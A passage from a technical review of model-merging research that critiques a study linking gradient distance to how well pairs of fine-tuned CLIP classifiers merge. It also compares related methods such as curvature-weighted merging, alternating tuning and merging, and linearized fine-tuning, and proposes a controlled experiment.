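This works because the difference between the gradients equals the summed curvature of the two losses times the difference between the weights. Unlike the angle between the task vectors, it therefore reflects how sharply the losses curve between the two models.

If the images were shared, there is a good theoretical reason for distance to predict how well averaging works better than cosine does. If each model was given only its own task's images, the distance probably reflects leftover error and noise. The images seem to have been shared for the input gradients, since Zhou and colleagues want to know whether two models focus on the same regions of an image, which makes little sense if the images differ. But the main text's wording suggests that the encoder gradients were computed on each task's own images.

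### The two appeals to earlier work

Zhou and colleagues justify the gradient measures by saying that gradient alignment correlates with success in multi-task learning, citing the PCGrad paper by Yu and colleagues. But Yu and colleagues tested whether editing gradients improves training, not whether the cosine between them predicts success. Wang and colleagues' translation experiments and Zhang and Cheng's toxicity tests would have been better support, though these also compare two gradients at one shared set of weights.

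For merging, the study of 190 pairs cites Daheim and colleagues' work on gradient mismatch. Measuring that mismatch requires a jointly trained model, which the study does not have.

How closely gradient distance resembles gradient mismatch again depends on which images the models process. If both fine-tuned models process the same mixture of images, their gradients are of the same loss at two sets of weights. The difference between them then resembles gradient mismatch, except that the second fine-tuned model replaces the joint one. If each model processes only its own images, both the loss and the weights differ, and Daheim and colleagues' formula gives no reason to expect the distance to predict anything.

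### Why the merging methods seem to disagree

Zhou and colleagues argue that what makes two models compatible depends on the merging method. They compared the five measures with the largest coefficients for each method. In the ViT-B/16 results, the top five are the same for averaging, DARE and TSV. Task arithmetic and TIES also share a top five with each other, but the two groups have only the encoder-gradient distance and the input-gradient distance in common.

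The methods are less independent than they appear in this comparison. Plain averaging of two models is task arithmetic with a scaling coefficient λ of 0.5. Zhou and colleagues fixed λ at 0.3 for task arithmetic, so for each pair the two methods produce models on the same straight line, with the task arithmetic model a little closer to the base model. Applying DARE before averaging (here dropping 90 percent of the fine-tuning changes) produces the same weights on average as plain averaging, with added noise, which explains why the correlations for averaging with and without DARE are nearly identical.

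TIES also uses a scaling coefficient of 0.3, after discarding the smallest 80 percent of each task vector's changes. The two methods that differ from the rest are therefore the ones that multiply the combined change by 0.3, and they also have the lowest normalized accuracy. Increasing the coefficient from 0.3 to 0.5, without changing the direction of the combined change, raised average normalized accuracy from 91.0 to 95.9 percent. Much of the loss under task arithmetic may therefore come from using too little of each task vector rather than from interference between the tasks.

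If so, the loss would depend heavily on how well the base model could already do each task, and none of the 28 measures includes the base model's accuracy. This could explain why activation similarity fails for task arithmetic and TIES. Choosing λ on validation data, as Ilharco and colleagues did, would show whether the difference between the methods remains.

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, reported more disagreement between methods. It covered only ViT-B/16 and four methods, including isotropic merging (Marczak and colleagues' method, which equalizes the singular values) but neither TIES nor DARE. On average, two methods shared 46.7 percent of their top five measures, and their coefficients had the same sign 55.3 percent of the time. In the later version, Zhou and colleagues report 64.0 and 79.3 percent. Part of this rise may come from adding DARE, which nearly duplicates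 averaging.

The importance of gradients also changed between versions. In the first version, removing the measures of each layer's directions weakened the predictions most, by 0.123 on average, while removing the gradient measures weakened them by only 0.064. The later version reverses this order. Zhou and colleagues changed the set of methods and also made the L1 penalty part of the main analysis, so it is hard to know which change caused the reversal. The ranking of the groups of measures is therefore less certain than the agreement between the two CLIP models suggests. In both versions, a larger gradient distance predicted a less successful merge under every merging method.

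### A property of the pair or of each model

Zhou and colleagues present their results as evidence against the view of Rahamim and colleagues that mergeability depends mainly on the individual model rather than the pair. Their test does not separate these two possibilities well. When one task is set aside, each of its 19 partners still appears in 18 of the pairs used for fitting, and the outcome includes the partner's own accuracy after merging. A predictor that learned to recognize models that merge badly with all the others could therefore do well even if no particular combination of tasks mattered.

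If gradient distance mostly reflects length, it is well suited to picking out such models. A simple comparison would predict each pair's result from its partner's average result in the fitting pairs, using none of the 28 measures. If this did about as well as the predictor, the predictor would have found properties of single models. A fuller analysis would give every model one score, predict each pair's result by adding its two models' scores, and test how much of the remaining variation the pairwise measures explain.

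The tasks also overlap, so the unseen task is not entirely new. MNIST, EMNIST and KMNIST all contain small greyscale images of handwritten characters, and CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 all contain small photographs of everyday things. When one of these is set aside, similar tasks remain in the fitting data.

### Beyond pairs of image classifiers

The study has only one fine-tuned model for each task and version of CLIP, so it can't show how much the results depend on the training run. It covers only pairs, and Zheng and Allen-Blanchette found that even perfect knowledge about pairs can lead to wrong conclusions about triples. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the restriction to pairs and warn that other architectures may behave differently.

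The closest comparison with language models is Cao and colleagues' experiment on 28 pairs, which did not include gradients. There too, similarity between the models' internal outputs predicted merging better than the cosine between task vectors did. But hidden-state similarity correlated significantly with the loss under task arithmetic and TIES and not under DARE, whereas activation similarity in CLIP predicts merging success only under DARE. Differences in scaling might explain this as easily as the difference between images and text.

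Extending the gradient comparison to language models would also require deciding which measures to report, a choice that matters less for classifiers. A language model's loss covers every word of an answer, so the length of its gradient depends on how long the answers are and how they are written, as well as on the remaining error. Reporting only the distance between gradients would mix these effects together. Reporting the cosine and the two gradient lengths separately, with a second sample of examples to measure the noise, would avoid that.

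## Does making gradients more alike improve merging?

Among the 190 pairs, models whose gradients were further apart merged less well. Bringing the gradients closer together would help only if the distance itself makes merging worse, rather than something correlated with it, such as error left over from fine-tuning. Several groups have made relevant changes to how they fine-tune or merge models. Most of these changes improved merging, but none altered only the direction of the gradients.

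### Penalizing long gradients

Zhou and colleagues ran one such experiment after finding that gradient distance had the largest coefficients in their predictor. They fine-tuned the 20 ViT-B/16 classifiers with a penalty added to the ordinary loss. The penalty was the squared length of the loss gradient, summed over layers. They then merged all 190 pairs and compared normalized accuracy with and without it:

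| Merging method | No penalty | With penalty | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 91.02% | 91.74% | +0.72 |
| DARE | 95.63% | 96.28% | +0.65 |
| TSV | 98.18% | 98.57% | +0.39 |
| Plain averaging | 95.86% | 96.25% | +0.39 |
| TIES | 84.15% | 84.04% | −0.11 |
| Average | 92.97% | 93.38% | +0.41 |

The gains are small, but merging had lost little accuracy to begin with. For TSV, the penalty removed about a fifth of that loss.

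Zhou and colleagues read this as evidence that encouraging gradient similarity makes models easier to merge. But the penalty acts on the length of each model's gradient separately and never compares gradients between models, so it can shrink the distance between two gradients without changing their cosine. Zhou and colleagues also expect the penalty to keep the models closer to the base model, which would make merging easier by itself. When a merge adds another task's vector to a fully trained model, the damage grows roughly with the square of that vector's length, so shortening the vector by 10 percent without changing its direction reduces the damage by about 19 percent.

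The paper doesn't report the gradient distance, the cosine or the distance from the base model after training with the penalty, so it is unclear which of these changed. The models may not have stayed closer to the base model. For the loss ½x², the gradient is x and the penalty adds 2x, so plain gradient descent takes a step three times as long towards the same minimum. Training also used AdamW, a variant of Adam, whose step size depends little on the overall scale of the gradient.

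Normalized accuracy could also rise because the separate models got worse. If a merged model scores 82 percent and the separate models score 90, normalized accuracy is 91.1 percent. If the separate models drop to 89.3 and the merged model stays at 82, normalized accuracy rises to 91.8 percent, an increase about as large as task arithmetic's. Zhou and colleagues don't report the separate models' accuracy with the penalty.

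Comparing the merging methods doesn't give a clear answer either. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure of TIES to their predictor for that method giving less weight to gradients. But task arithmetic gained more than plain averaging, even though its predictor relies less on gradients than the one for averaging. DARE, which here is plain averaging with random noise, gained 0.26 points more than averaging without the noise. The difference may be due to chance, or the penalty may have led the models to flatter regions of the loss, where noise in the weights does less harm.

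### Weighting the merge by curvature

Daheim and colleagues leave the fine-tuned models as they are and change how to combine them. They start from their exact formula for the merged model's error. Replacing each gradient mismatch with its first-order Taylor approximation, such as H_A(w_J − w_A) for task A, and solving for w_J gives a merging rule. For two tasks with coefficients α and β, it is

merged = base + H̄⁻¹[α(H₀ + H_A)(w_A − base) + β(H₀ + H_B)(w_B − base)]

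H₀ sets how strongly fine-tuning pulls each weight back towards the base model, and H̄ = H₀ + αH_A + βH_B. The full matrices are far too large to store, so Daheim and colleagues keep one number per weight, an estimate of the diagonal of the Fisher information computed from squared gradients on the training data. If task A is very sensitive to a weight and task B is not, the merged weight ends up close to its value in model A.

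In the two-weight example with the penalty and k = 4, task arithmetic gives (½, ½), with a loss of 0.625 on each task. The curvature-weighted rule gives (⅙, ⅙), which is exactly the joint model, and lowers the loss on each task to 0.40. But the cosine between the two task gradients at the merged model also falls, from −0.47 to −0.98. The rule removes the gradient mismatch but increases the gradient conflict, because the task gradients point in nearly opposite directions near the best compromise. Its success is therefore not evidence that merging needs the tasks' gradients to agree.

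Daheim and colleagues tested it on their RoBERTa models for classifying reviews:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Joint training | 95.0% |
| Curvature-weighted rule, no tuning | 94.5% |
| Task arithmetic, scaling tuned on test data | 94.4% |
| TIES | 94.2% |
| Plain averaging | 94.1% |
| Task arithmetic, full task vectors | 91.8% |

The rule beats untuned task arithmetic by 2.7 points, but tuning a single scaling coefficient recovers 2.6 of them. That coefficient was chosen on the test data, which inflates task arithmetic's score, but plain averaging needs no tuning and also comes within 0.4 points of the rule. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from not overshooting. The plot of mismatch against test error is also affected, because it compares the rule with untuned task arithmetic, and shrinking the task vectors would probably have lowered both mismatch and error.

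On eight image tasks, the rule did about as well as task arithmetic at small scaling coefficients and much better at large ones, where task arithmetic did worse than the base model. Its best result was only slightly better than task arithmetic's. Its main practical benefit is that a developer without validation data is less likely to choose a bad coefficient.

In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) reran the review experiment with an estimate of curvature that takes less computation. They reused Adam's running averages of the squared gradients instead of computing the Fisher estimate after training. Average accuracy was 94.00 percent with this substitute, 93.99 percent with the original estimate, which had taken about seven minutes to compute, and 93.88 percent with plain averaging. When they weighted the datasets by size, plain averaging and the original estimate both gave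 95.9 percent, and the substitute gave 96.4 percent. *Bridging Training and Merging Through Momentum-Aware Optimization* (2025) also reuses optimizer statistics to measure curvature for merging.

Curvature seemed to matter more when Li and colleagues merged eight versions of the language model T5 with an older rule, which leaves out the base model and averages the weights in proportion to their Fisher estimates. Accuracy was 48.5 percent with plain averaging, 53.6 percent with the Fisher estimate and 58.0 percent with the substitute. However, the Fisher estimate beat the substitute when they merged each model's best checkpoint instead of its final one. On one task, the Fisher estimate lowered accuracy from 45.1 to 12.6 percent.

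For images, *Model Merging on Loss Landscapes* gives a cleaner comparison. It adds curvature to a method that uses the same main directions of change as TSV. This raised average accuracy across eight tasks by 1.10 points for the smallest of three CLIP models, 0.48 for the next and 0.06 for the largest, with the overall scale chosen separately for each method. The paper attributes the smaller gains in larger models to curvature that differs less between tasks, leaving less to correct.

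### Merging more often

Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2024), in *ATM*, change the schedule. ATM stands for alternating tuning and merging:

1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the current model on each task for one epoch.
2. Average the task vectors and add the result, scaled, to the current model.
3. Discard the copies and start again from the merged model.

In a test on eight image tasks with ViT-B/16, merging once after ten epochs of training per task gave about 72 percent average accuracy, while merging after each of the ten epochs gave 88 percent. Merging thirty times, with three times as much training, gave 90 percent, compared with 94 percent for separate models. Extra fine-tuning did not improve the methods that merge only once.

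This is by far the largest improvement among these experiments. A better overall scale can't explain much of it, since task arithmetic with tuned settings reached only 73 percent. The improvement probably comes from computing each task's gradients at weights that already include the other tasks' changes, which lets training correct damage from the last merge.

ATM therefore changes where the gradients are computed, without requiring them to agree. The more often it merges, the closer it comes to joint training, which ends with two tasks' gradients pointing in opposite directions. Even if frequent merging makes gradients more alike early in training, it need not do so by the end. Frequent merging also keeps the tasks' copies of the model closer together and gives each task repeated chances to recover performance lost in merging, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

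ATM also requires every task's training data in every round, so it can't combine finished models that a developer has downloaded. A second version starts from the task-arithmetic model and fine-tunes on validation data only. It raised average accuracy from 73 to 80 percent, but accuracy on satellite images fell from 83 to 54 percent.

### Fine-tuning a linear approximation

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues changed the network itself. They fine-tuned its first-order approximation at the base weights and merged the resulting task vectors in the same approximation. These are the average accuracies after merging eight image tasks, with normalized accuracy in brackets:

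| CLIP model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Linearized fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 71.4% (76.5%) | 76.5% (85.4%) |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.5% (80.0%) | 81.3% (86.0%) |
| ViT-L/14 | 85.1% (88.8%) | 88.5% (93.5%) |

The approximation has the same task gradients at the base weights as the original network, yet merging improved by 3.4 to 5.8 points. This is direct evidence that something other than gradient similarity at the base model can improve merging.

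Similarity may still matter, because linearization changes training after the first step. The output gradients stay fixed during training instead of shifting with the weights, so fine-tuning follows a different path and produces different task vectors. The curvature of the losses also changes. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues credit weight disentanglement for the improvement, but they didn't measure gradient similarity at the fine-tuned weights.

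Linearity isn't enough to make merging work without pretraining. Linearized fine-tuning from random weights produced separate ViT-B/32 models with 27.8 percent accuracy, but the merged model scored only 3.8 percent.

### Projecting gradients during merging

In *Modeling Multi-Task Model Merging as Adaptive Projective Gradient Descent*, Wei, Tang and colleagues (2025) come closest to applying the logic of PCGrad to merging. They have no training data, so they use the weights alone to define a loss that measures the gap between the merged model and the separate ones. They reduce this loss by gradient descent on changes to the task vectors. To protect knowledge that the tasks share, they project each step using a subspace built from all the tasks. They also give each task its own merging coefficient, which they treat as a learning rate.

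They report better results than earlier methods on image and language tasks. But the optimization changes the direction and length of the task vectors as well as the coefficients, so something other than the projection may have improved the final accuracy. The optimization also uses gradients of a substitute loss, which may agree more or less closely than the task gradients do.

Wei and colleagues' analysis of earlier methods is more informative. They observe that task vectors are already close to orthogonal, and that pushing them further apart loses shared knowledge, especially between similar tasks. They also find that removing conflicting changes discards information the individual tasks need. If the same weight changes both cause conflict and carry a task's skill, merging methods shouldn't aim to remove all the conflict.

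A follow-up, *Closed-Form Spectral Regularization for Multi-Task Model Merging* (Wei, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), gives further evidence that less measured interference is not always better. It considers methods that minimize an estimate of the interference between tasks in each layer. An exact formula gives the minimum, but it produces worse merged models than a few hundred steps of gradient descent. Wei, Cheng and colleagues attribute this to noise. Suppose the estimated interference has a curvature of only 0.01 in some direction, and noise shifts its gradient there by 0.05. The noise makes the exact solution move the weights by 5 in that direction, whereas 100 gradient descent steps of size 0.1 move them by about 0.5.

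### The missing experiment

None of the experiments above varies the gradient cosine while holding gradient length, distance from the base model and accuracy on each task fixed, so none directly tests whether more similar gradients improve merging.

A simple calculation shows that such a test could succeed. Let the two losses be ½|w − p|² and ½|w − q|², with the base model at the origin and both p and q at a distance of 1 from it. The gradients at the base model are −p and −q, so their lengths are always 1 and their cosine is that of the angle between p and q. Fine-tuning takes each model a distance of 1 and reduces its own loss to zero. Only the angle can vary. Adding both task vectors with scaling coefficient λ gives each task a loss of

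½[(1 − λ)² + λ²] − λ(1 − λ) × cosine

| Cosine | Loss at λ = 0.3 | Loss at λ = 0.5 | Loss at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.395 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.185 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

With equal curvature, a higher cosine improves averaging but has no effect when the merge adds the full task vectors. A real experiment should try several scaling coefficients, since a null result at just one would prove little.

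With neural networks, it could go like this:

1. Fine-tune model B on its task in the usual way.
2. Fine-tune many copies of model A with an extra term that pushes the cosine between A's and B's gradients towards −0.2, 0 or 0.2. Compute both gradients on the same examples, drawn from both tasks, because each model's gradient on its own task is close to zero after training.
3. Hold every copy at the same distance from the base model, and compare only copies with equal gradient lengths and equal held-out accuracy on A's task.
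4. Measure the cosine again on new examples, in case the copies have only fitted the ones used in training.
5. Merge each copy with B, and also with an unrelated model C.

With the lengths fixed at r, the gradient distance is r√(2 − 2 × cosine), so a higher cosine always means a smaller distance. Making a second set of copies with the cosine fixed and the length varied would show how much of the earlier correlation came from length.

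The merges with C control for general robustness. The extra term might lead model A to a flatter region, where it would merge better with any partner. If the copies with a higher cosine to B improve just as much when merged with C, their agreement with B is not the cause.

If merged accuracy varied between fine-tuning runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the experiment would need around 25 runs per group to detect a difference of 0.4 points, which is about the size of the penalty's average effect. It would take much less compute to start with the models that Zhou and colleagues have already trained with and without the penalty, and to measure and report their gradient lengths, cosines, distances from the base model and separate accuracies.

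Curvature is the hardest thing to control, because a term that changes how two models' gradients line up on shared examples will usually also change the curvature between them. The experiment should therefore measure how sharply A's loss curves along B's task vector. If copies with equal curvature merged equally well regardless of their cosine, the cosine would indicate compatibility without causing it, and fine-tuning should target the curvature instead.
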